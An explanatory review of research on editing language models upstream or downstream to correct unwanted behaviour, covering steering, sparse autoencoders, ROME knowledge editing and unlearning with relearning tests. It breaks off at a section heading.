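# Editing Upstream or Downstream Concepts to Correct Unwanted Model Behaviour

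## What it means to edit a concept upstream or downstream

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers often find that a model does something they do not want, such as repeating an outdated fact or praising plainly bad work. They can train it on better examples of the behaviour. They can also find and change a representation inside the network that contributes to the behaviour.

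An *upstream concept* is an internal representation that helps cause other representations, and through them the model's behaviour. A *downstream* (or *output-proximal*) feature is a representation that mainly affects the model's words or actions directly. Suppose a model praises bad essays because it represents their writers as easily hurt. An upstream edit would change how the model represents the writer, while a downstream edit would leave that representation alone and suppress the praise. The upstream edit might also stop the model from agreeing with the same writer's false claims, even if nobody had thought to test for that, but it might also make the model brusque with someone in mourning. Whether real edits follow this pattern is an empirical question, and the evidence is scattered across several lines of research that use different terms.

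### How a transformer builds an answer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. A layer has two parts: attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as a sum, which for a single token position comes to:

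hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, aₗ is what attention adds in that layer, and mₗ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, usually one with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer adds information to the stream, where it stays unless another layer deletes it. An early layer can therefore pass information straight to a late layer, or to the model's output, without the layers in between using it.

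A layer's depth is still a rough guide to what it is doing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", they read the residual stream layer by layer with the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The lens returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Here, the intermediate layers gave "orange", "fruit" and "thinking", and the last few gave "edly", the letters the model was about to write.

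### Features and sparse autoencoders

A model's *activations* are the vectors it computes as it runs. A *feature* is a direction in those activations that represents something a person can name. In 2024 Anthropic described a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that lay close to features for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*. Single neurons are poor units for this kind of work because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

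A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. For an activation x it computes

f = σ(Ex + b)  and  x̂ = Df + c

The matrices E and D and the offsets b and c are learned, and σ sets weak entries to zero. The list f is very long and mostly zeros. Each entry gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while keeping f sparse.

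A feature's label can mislead about what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates *input features*, which capture patterns in the text a model reads, from *output features*, which promote particular words in the text it writes. In Google's Gemma 2 models, Arad and colleagues amplified a layer-8 feature that responds to the word "primary". Moderate strengths did nothing useful, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a layer-22 feature for hair, at the right strength, produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. When they scored 100 random features from every layer, input features dominated the first half of the network and output features the last third. Features in the middle scored low on both counts. The middle is the natural place to look for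 upstream concepts, but neither the words that trigger a feature nor the words it promotes will reliably identify them there.

### Steering, knowledge editing and unlearning

*Steering* adds or removes a direction in the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αd

where d is the direction and α the strength. A negative α pushes the concept down, and subtracting the whole component of h along d removes it. A *swap* measures how much of h lies along the directions for two concepts, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the rest of h as it was. Steering never touches the weights, so the original model returns as soon as the steering stops.

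*Knowledge editing* changes a model's version of a chosen fact. *Locate-then-edit* methods estimate which weights are responsible for the fact and change only those. Examples are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced, and its successor MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once. *Unlearning* removes chosen knowledge or a chosen ability from a model. One well-known example is a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B that lost its knowledge of Harry Potter.

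Both kinds of change are meant to be narrow. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tests whether they are. Its pipeline uses broad banks of prompts to compare a model before and after an intervention and looks for unintended differences. Its cases include the Harry Potter model and a Llama 3 8B model after ten successive ROME edits.

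Developers can apply each of these techniques upstream or downstream. For example, they can steer either the concept of a country or the disposition to write "Paris", and they can edit the weights to change either one.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of an upstream edit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built an approximate copy of the model in which interpretable features replace the MLP neurons, and traced which features promoted which. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", promoted a group of features that make the model say "Austin".

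They then tested the diagram on the real model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected a separate group of "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group instead, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

To swap Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They hadn't edited any feature for Sacramento; the later steps computed the new capital from the new state. A downstream edit would have suppressed "say Austin" and promoted "say Sacramento", which would give the same answer here but leave Texas in place for any other question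 that depends on the state. "Upstream" is a relative term, since Texas is upstream of Austin but downstream of Dallas.

The Dallas case is a single, selected prompt, and even there a shortcut to the answer ran alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Gurnee and colleagues later ran a more systematic test on 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping the unspoken middle concept for a random one of the same type. On a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The swap made the correct new answer the top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concept worked a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is evidence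 that the swap doesn't work merely because the spider direction already contains a trace of "8", since in that case both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Editing a representation affects the computations that use it, but a model may have other routes to the same information. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the answer about the currency changed too. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76, or 101 at double strength. Failures tended to occur where the original concept was only weakly present. Another experiment gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the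 passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

An edit meant to change an upstream concept can instead act directly on the output. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried similar edits, mainly on Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state as well as in the residual stream. In two-step tasks, the edited models often gave the substituted concept itself as the answer. For example, if replacing Brazil with Mexico should change the answer to "Spanish", a model failing in this way would answer "Mexico".

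### Four senses of "upstream"

Researchers use the word in at least four ways, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The simplest definition of upstream is *an earlier layer*. It is easy to measure and often a reasonable proxy. But the residual stream lets information bypass layers, so an early representation may not affect a later one. The layer-8 "primary" feature is early, but amplifying it gave no useful control over the text.

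For correcting behaviour, the most important sense of "upstream" is an earlier node in the model's own causal graph, as Texas is for Austin. Successful steering is not enough to show that a concept is upstream in this sense. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on names the model does not recognise. Pushing the feature far beyond its normal values makes the model decline to answer, but setting it to values within its natural range barely changes anything. The strong effect therefore need not reflect what ordinarily makes the model decline. Che and Li instead propose tests that use only values the feature takes on real inputs. *Installation* copies the value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into a matched prompt that does not, and *removal* copies in the other direction. *Downstream rescue* disturbs the model at an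 earlier point, restores the feature afterwards, and measures how much of the behaviour comes back. A set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M scored high on both sufficiency and use, though how high depended on the method used to write the values in.

In a third, logical sense, an upstream concept is *a premise from which other facts follow*. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and defines the *ripple effect* of an edit as the set of other facts that ought to change with it. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to a new team, for example, his league and country of residence may have to change too. These dependencies hold between facts about the world, and the network may not be organised to match. Two statements can imply each other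 without either causing the other inside the model. Meng and colleagues found that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

Finally, "upstream" can mean *a cause in the training data*. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it wasn't interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour. Concepts such as "ethical" and "honest" now appeared in the model's activations in those uninterrupted contexts, and removing them largely undid the improvement. In this experiment, the training data changed the behaviour through concepts that were upstream in the causal sense, without anyone choosing a layer or feature to edit. Other training methods could change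 the same behaviour while leaving those concepts unchanged.

### ROME: an early write with a late target

ROME shows how one edit can be upstream in one respect and downstream in another. The standard example changes the location of the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. Meng and colleagues view the second weight matrix in an MLP as a memory that stores pairs of vectors: a *key*, which represents the subject, retrieves a *value*, which carries properties of that subject. ROME writes a single new pair into this memory:

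Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ,  with  Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

- W is the original weight matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k∗ is the key for the subject. ROME reads it off inside the MLP at the subject's last token, and averages over 50 short random openings so that it does not depend on one context.
- v∗ is the value that the matrix should return for this subject after the edit.
- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from Wikipedia. Its inverse C⁻¹ turns the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily.
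- Λ is a column vector: the gap between the value wanted and the value the matrix now returns, divided by a number that makes the sum come out exactly.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another, hence "rank one".

Multiplying Ŵ by k∗ gives Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗, as required. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk. This interference is small, but generally not zero, when k has little in common with k∗ by that measure.

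These edits are upstream in terms of where they are made in the model. They generalized best at around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. They act on the subject's last token during *fact lookup*, the stage that adds a subject's attributes to the residual stream.

ROME finds the new value v∗ differently. It substitutes a trial vector for the MLP's output at that token and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model gives a high probability to "Paris" as the next word. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", to preserve the kind of thing the subject is. Nothing in the objective requires the vector to resemble the one the model would have formed had it learned in training that the tower stood in Paris. So ROME edits an early-to-middle layer but chooses the edit by its effect on the output. When a ROME edit fails to carry over to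 a related question, the failure alone does not show whether the choice of layer or the objective was at fault.

### A small causal model

A toy example with numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. Let U be the concept "this writer is easily hurt" and let V be a separate cause, a tendency to defer to confident people. Both start at 1. The model has two unwanted behaviours, praising bad essays (B1) and agreeing with false claims (B2), and one useful behaviour, gentleness with people in distress (G):

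B1 = 0.8U  
B2 = 0.6U + 0.3V  
G = 0.5U

| Edit | B1 | B2 | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Set U to 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Halve U | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Set B1 to 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Set B1 and B2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Setting U to 0 removes both the praise and the gentleness, and cuts the false agreement from 0.9 to 0.3. The remaining 0.3 comes from V, which the edit doesn't change. Halving U produces half of each change, so no strength of edit on U can remove the flattery and keep the gentleness. Setting B1 to 0 affects nothing else, wanted or unwanted.

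A developer would call the fall in B2 good *generalization*, because the intended change extends to behaviour that was not used to make the edit. The fall in G is a *side effect*, a change the edit was not meant to make. In the equations, both are effects on variables that depend on U, and they differ only in whether the developer wanted them.

The last row would be the best option if developers could list every unwanted behaviour in advance. If they later discover a third behaviour, B3 = 0.4U, the edit to U will already have removed it, while the edits to B1 and B2 will have left it in place.

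Real networks break the toy example's assumptions. They may hold several copies of U, or routes around it, as with the Spanish passage. Forcing U to 0 may push activations outside their normal range. B1 may also have downstream effects of its own, because the text a model generates becomes part of its input, so praise in the first sentence can affect the fifth.

### Measuring what an edit did

Research on knowledge editing has three standard scores. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) gives them in compact form, each as an average over test questions:

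score = average of 1[f(x) = y]

where f(x) is the edited model's most probable answer to question x, and the bracket counts 1 if that answer equals y and 0 if not. For *efficacy*, x is the edited question itself ("Which fictional universe does Superman belong to?") and y is the new answer. For *generalization*, x is a paraphrase of it. For *specificity*, x is an unrelated question, such as who holds the record for home runs in baseball, and y is whatever the model answered before the edit.

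Efficacy alone does little to distinguish editing methods. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a set of false facts to insert, and measured efficacy as the share of edits after which the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one. Plain fine-tuning and ROME both reached 100%. On paraphrased prompts, fine-tuning scored 87.9% and ROME 96.4%. The methods differed most on neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct. Fine-tuning often spread the new answer to these subjects too and scored 40.4%, while ROME scored 75.4% and the unedited model 78.1%.

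Later work gives reasons to distrust all three scores. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added negated questions, for which the inserted answer is wrong, and subtracted the cases in which edited models gave that answer anyway. Very little of the apparent success remained for any method, which suggests that the edits had mostly tied a word to a subject. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) objects to specificity tests with fixed correct answers. These tests mark answers only as right or wrong, but damage comes in degrees, so a method can appear to have done almost no damage when the model's behaviour has shifted.

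*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) defines the side effect of swapping one concept for another as the share of questions about a third concept that the model answered correctly before the swap but not after. On Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's own method scored 0.56 for redirecting the answer and had a side effect of 0.21. A weaker method scored 0.16 with a side effect of 0.06, and a third scored 0.35 with a side effect of 0.19. Side effects therefore do not rise in proportion to the redirection score, and the choice of direction matters as well as the strength of the edit.

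Generalization is the hardest to define, because a paraphrase differs so little from the original question. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that an edited model should also apply the new knowledge to complex tasks it has not seen. The paper applies several classic editing methods to the latest models, uses the edited models as ordinary chatbots, and reports generalization that the field's earlier results gave little reason to expect. It also argues that many different models would fit any given set of edit examples equally well, and that poorly understood biases in the editing algorithm determine which one it produces. If so, two edits at the same place with the same examples can still differ in how far they generalize.

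There are three positions on where a developer should focus. The first is to edit upstream, where the model looks up a fact or forms a concept, so that everything that depends on that fact or concept changes too. The second is to edit near the output, where a feature affects the words directly and little else depends on it. The third is to focus less on location and more on the training target, on the view that what a developer optimises the model to produce determines how far a change spreads, wherever in the network it occurs.

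## The case for editing where knowledge is looked up

Suppose a developer trains a model until it no longer completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The training may have changed what the model retrieves when it processes the name, or it may have changed only the later layers, so that they suppress the word after this particular prompt. Retesting with the same prompt wouldn't distinguish these cases. But if the early layers still add "basketball" to the residual stream, the model could produce the word again in response to a multiple-choice question or a new phrasing, or after a little more training.

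The main argument for editing upstream, made by Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, is that an adversary can look for another way to extract knowledge as long as it remains in the residual stream, so an edit should stop it from getting there. This works only if recall has an early stage that supplies the fact for every later use, and developers can find that stage.

### Two stages of recall

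In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) looked for such stages in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They gave each model about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. A typical CounterFact prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

The early stage, fact lookup, adds attributes at the subject's last token whether or not the prompt is about them. Geva and colleagues turned the vector at that token into scores for every word in the vocabulary. For Iron Man, the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of the top 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Cancelling the output of the early MLPs at that token cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

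In the later stage, *fact extraction*, attention heads in the upper layers carry the requested attribute to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the prompts, the model's final answer was the word that attention promoted most strongly in at least one layer. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads selected an attribute rather than just copying the most prominent one.

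Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied a narrower case in more detail: how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of about 1,500 athletes. Attention in the first two layers joins the parts of the name together, the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and later attention heads extract it. They could not trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer. In hindsight, they did not find this very surprising, because memorized facts have so little structure. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help you work out what George Brett plays. Changing the lookup therefore means targeting a range of layers.

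### Finding the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, which are larger than the models in the earlier studies, so they had to locate the lookup stage again. For the athletes, they used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the sport from the model's activations after each layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so the researchers treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage.

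Probes need a small set of possible answers, which CounterFact does not have, so Guo and colleagues used *path patching* there. This method corrupts the signal along only one route between two components and measures how the answer changes. They first found the heads and MLPs that affect the answer directly, and treated these as the extraction mechanism. Then they patched the routes from each MLP into that mechanism and kept the MLPs with the largest effect.

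They contrast this with *output tracing*, their name for methods that rank components only by how much they affect the answer. One is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in developing ROME. It corrupts the prompt, restores one part of the network at a time, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Another is attribution patching, a faster approximation of the same kind of test.

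Guo and colleagues expected output tracing to favour extraction, because many facts pass through the same extraction components while the lookup is spread thinly over several layers. The results for attribution patching matched this expectation. For an edit of 16 CounterFact facts, it selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing gave more mixed results, selecting 30% of the extraction parameters and 36% of the lookup parameters, and on Gemma-2-9B it did pick out some of the lookup layers.

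Nanda had raised a related worry in a reply to a reader of *Fact Finding*, writing that optimizing a model's behaviour cannot distinguish a real edit from a new fact in another layer that cancels the old one. Nanda described ROME as "inserting louder facts that drown out the old ones". By then, Hase and colleagues had shown that edits can succeed in layers other than those that causal tracing picks out, which many readers took as a reason to stop localizing altogether. Guo and colleagues concluded instead that the field had been localizing the wrong stage.

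### Editing athletes and CounterFact facts

The experiments covered several kinds of edit:

- **Individual athletes.** Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes and gave each one a wrong sport at random.
- **A whole sport.** They turned every basketball player, for example, into a golfer. In a separate unlearning task, they removed the sport without putting another in its place.
- **CounterFact.** They replaced 16 or 64 facts with false ones, using only facts to which the model gave a probability above 50%. They also tried 64 facts in four successive batches of 16.

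For each edit they froze everything outside the chosen components and trained the rest to minimize

L = λ₁L_injection + λ₂L_retain + λ₃L_SFT

The first term rewards the new answers, the second rewards correct answers to other facts, and the third rewards ordinary prediction of general text. The λs weight the three terms. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections had the same number of trainable parameters. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also trained all the MLPs and, separately, the whole model. They chose the learning rates without using the robustness tests below.

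The methods did about equally well on the prompt format used in training, but not on multiple-choice questions. After the edits to individual athletes, models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more often than models edited using causal tracing or by training the whole model, by over 40 percentage points. On CounterFact, lookup edits also generalised best to multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, and affected neighbouring facts slightly less.

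When Guo and colleagues changed a whole sport to golf, the methods performed about equally. One plausible reason is that the model can learn a single substitution, "basketball" to "golf", instead of many separate facts, and later layers can make that substitution just as well as early ones.

The results for unlearning basketball show how much the format of the test matters. The first two columns give the share of basketball players for whom the model still named the right sport. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

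| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |

Attribution patching looks perfect on the original prompt, but the model still picks basketball in 77% of the multiple-choice questions. This is strong evidence against editing the extraction stage. The evidence for restricting an edit to the lookup stage is weaker, because training the whole model gets most of the same benefit and loses only a little general knowledge. Also, a model that had only lost the knowledge should score about 0.25, the expected score for guessing among the four sports. The lookup edit's score of 0.110 therefore suggests that it taught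 the model, to some extent, to avoid the right answer.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the size of the edit could explain the results. They trained masks that set chosen weights to zero, instead of adjusting the weights, and compared masks of equal size. The lookup edits still carried over best to multiple-choice questions, though the paraphrase and neighbour tests on CounterFact showed no significant differences.

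When the masks could zero weights anywhere, training concentrated on the extraction heads. It removed 1.3% of their weights, compared with 0.12% in the extraction MLPs and 0.10% in the lookup layers. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports a more extreme case in ResNet-18, an image classifier. When the researchers trained it to forget a class of images by giving those images random labels, about 99% of the gradient on one dataset and 89% on another fell in the late layers. The early layers barely changed, whichever weights the method was supposed to target.

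### Relearning as a test of removal

If an edit has only hidden a fact, a little further training may recover it. Guo and colleagues tested for this with a method from Deeb and Roger. They split the edited athletes into two halves, retrained the model on the true sports of one half, and tested it on the other. Learning one athlete's sport gives the model almost no information about another's, so any correct answers it regains on the untrained half should come from knowledge it still had after the edit.

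*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) explains in mathematical terms why hidden knowledge can resurface this way. Let φ_unl(x) be the final representation of an input x in the unlearned model, and let φ_retr(x) be the representation in a model retrained without the unwanted data. A matrix W, the *head*, turns representations into scores. The difference δ(x) = φ_retr(x) − φ_unl(x) has no effect on the scores as long as

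Wᵀδ(x) = 0 for every x.

The difference δ(x) can be large and still meet this condition, provided it is orthogonal to every column of W. But a gradient step on an example z adds a multiple of φ_unl(z) to each column, so δ(x) stays orthogonal to the columns only if it is also orthogonal to φ_unl(z). For this to hold through steps on enough different examples, δ(x) has to be zero. A model can therefore match the ideal on every prompt and still diverge from it after a little more training. The argument shows only that this can happen, not how often unlearned language models are in that state.

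In Guo and colleagues' study, retraining on half the athletes recovered up to 63% of the forgotten sports in the other half after output-tracing edits, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. However, edits that trained the whole model, all the MLPs, or random components resisted retraining nearly as well as the lookup edits. The result is again mainly evidence against editing the extraction stage.

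The test did not work on the other tasks either. When the edit covered a whole sport, every method regained 100%, because retraining on half the basketball players reasonably suggests the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no method regained more than 7%, so there was almost nothing to compare.

To look for leftover knowledge more directly, Guo and colleagues trained probes on unedited athletes and applied them to edited ones. After output-tracing edits, the probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. After lookup edits, they recovered it least often, and the new sport appeared earlier and more consistently than with any other method. On Gemma-2-9B, though, training the whole model or all the MLPs did about as well. Some of the gap also follows from the design, since an edit to later layers cannot change activations in earlier ones. The probes do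 confirm that the old fact is still present after such an edit, so another route through the model could use it.

Resistance to relearning also depends on more than where an edit is made. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) kept each unlearning objective fixed and changed only the update rule, from one that treats each weight separately to one that treats a weight matrix as a whole. Under every objective, relearning recovered less after the matrix-based rule. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), resistance depends on which directions in the representation an edit changes. Relearning easily reverses changes along the dominant directions, and edits that target minor ones last longer. If two edits use different objectives or update rules, a difference in relearning between them is therefore weak evidence about location.

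### Later tests with facts in known weights

Guo and colleagues had to infer where the facts were stored. In two later studies, researchers put facts into chosen weights and then tried to remove them. Their results seem to disagree at first.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B about fictitious authors by updating only a random 10% of the vectors in which the MLPs store information. They then unlearned those authors by training either the same vectors or an equally large set elsewhere. Across four unlearning methods, training the same vectors made no significant difference to the balance between forgetting and retaining (every p-value was above 0.3). Choosing those vectors did not help even when they trained the MLP outputs directly towards those of a model that had never seen the authors. They conclude that there may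 be no unique set of weights that has to change.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in 1B and 7B OLMo models. They divided the people into six groups and stored each group's details in a separate 5% of the weights. Then they measured the chance that an unlearning method had changed a random storage weight more than a random weight outside the store. A score of 0.5 means that the method targeted the storage weights no better than chance. For email addresses in the 1B model, SimNPO, the strongest ordinary method, scored 0.515, while an "oracle" that was given the right weights scored 0.915. Judging by the models' answers, though, SimNPO made the model forget almost as well as the oracle did.

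Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details by fine-tuning the models on other people's data and questioning them repeatedly. For email addresses, the oracle leaked the least. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME and MEMIT, leaked much of what it had supposedly removed. For numerical details, such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did.

The two findings are compatible, since Lee and colleagues did not test relearning. Editing the right weights might not improve forgetting as measured by a model's answers, yet still make the forgetting harder to undo. But the oracle in *LACUNA* also used a different training objective from the other methods, and that objective was not tested on the wrong weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of editing the right ones.

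Both studies also scattered the facts at random over nearly the whole depth of the network. They therefore test whether it helps to edit the right weights, but leave open whether it is better to edit an early stage than a late one. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It makes LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both images and text, forget particular people. Training the MLP layers that causal analysis ranked highest produced substantial forgetting with little loss elsewhere. Training random layers produced forgetting only when the rest of the model's knowledge collapsed too. The attention layers peaked strongly in causal tracing, but training them barely made the model forget. As with Guo and colleagues, a large effect on the answer was a poor guide to where to edit.

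Two other papers support editing knowledge where it is stored. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found vectors in the weights of two open models that encode concrete concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model ran. Ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines unwanted knowledge to chosen weights during pretraining, so that developers can remove it later. Recovering the removed knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU, a common method for unlearning in finished models. However, developers must decide what to remove before they train the model.

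### When there is no single source

The two-stage account simplifies how these networks recall facts. Geva and colleagues themselves found that extraction heads store some facts. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's own weights already linked the subject to the attribute. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes recall as a sum of several independent mechanisms, so editing one would leave the others in place.

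The balance between MLPs and attention also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early MLPs play the key role in recalling facts in GPT-style models, but that facts are more concentrated in attention in Qwen models. Guo and colleagues edited only MLPs, even though they had seen attention heads after layer 2 affect how the models represented an athlete's sport. They chose the MLPs by hand, based on earlier research, so applying the method to a different kind of model would require a new analysis.

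*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) also links late attention heads to failed edits. It searches for strings of tokens that make an unlearned model give its original answer again, and the particular heads it links to the recovered answers are mostly in the later layers. A lookup edit should have prevented the failure if those heads were passing on something the early layers still supplied, but not if they stored the fact themselves.

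Unwanted behaviour may not resemble a stored fact. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used circuit discovery to choose which components to train, and compared the results with those from training random components. The targets were hazardous biology knowledge and induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. The table shows forgetting (one minus accuracy on the target task) and accuracy on an unrelated task.

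| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Biology knowledge | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |

The advantage was small for knowledge and almost absent for forgetting the skill. Chen and colleagues attribute this to changes in the model's circuits during fine-tuning. Skills depend heavily on attention, and the attention components that matter for a task shift considerably, so a map made before fine-tuning becomes outdated. MLPs shift less, which is why localization looks better in studies of facts. If flattery or deception depends on attention as induction does, success with facts about athletes' sports is weak evidence for how to correct it.

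### What the position predicts

If the upstream position is right, an edit to the lookup stage should hold in formats not used in training, and retraining on some of the edited facts should not restore the others. The edit should also change answers to questions that use the fact as one step in a longer chain, provided that the later steps read from the place the developer edited. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tests this condition in models with an addressable memory. It checks whether the model uses the same memory component for a fact when asked about it directly and when the fact is the second step of a two-step question. Without that overlap, there is no reason to expect one edit to change both answers.

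The case for editing the lookup layers would be weaker if a random band of MLPs, trained with the same objective and number of parameters, generalized as well. Guo and colleagues ran this comparison and found that the lookup layers did clearly better on multiple-choice questions about individual athletes and CounterFact facts, but only slightly better on relearning. It would be a more serious problem if an edit close to the output passed the same tests, because then leaving the source intact would not matter in practice. Lookup edits could also pass every multiple-choice test but fail when the model has to reason from the new fact. For example, the model could output that Michael Jordan plays baseball but still reason as if he played basketball.

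## The case for editing close to the output

An edit to an early layer changes a model's behaviour only if later layers use what it changed. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards happiness at one early layer shifted the activations there, but the shift disappeared after a few layers and the behaviour stayed the same. The paper attributes this to self-repair, in which later layers undo a disturbance. Steering across a range of layers did affect the output. An edit close to the output avoids much of this problem because few layers remain that could undo the change or fail to use it.

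Late edits are also easier to check. If a feature promotes certain words directly, a developer can turn it up, run the model once and see whether those words become more likely. Checking an upstream edit means testing many behaviours, because the edit is meant to change all of them. Fewer computations also depend on a late feature. In the toy model, setting B1 to 0 changed nothing else. Suppressing a feature that only the last few layers can read should likewise change little else, at least until the model's own words become part of its input.

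If this is right, developers should choose features by their effect on the output, and worry much less about what activates them.

### Scoring features by their effects

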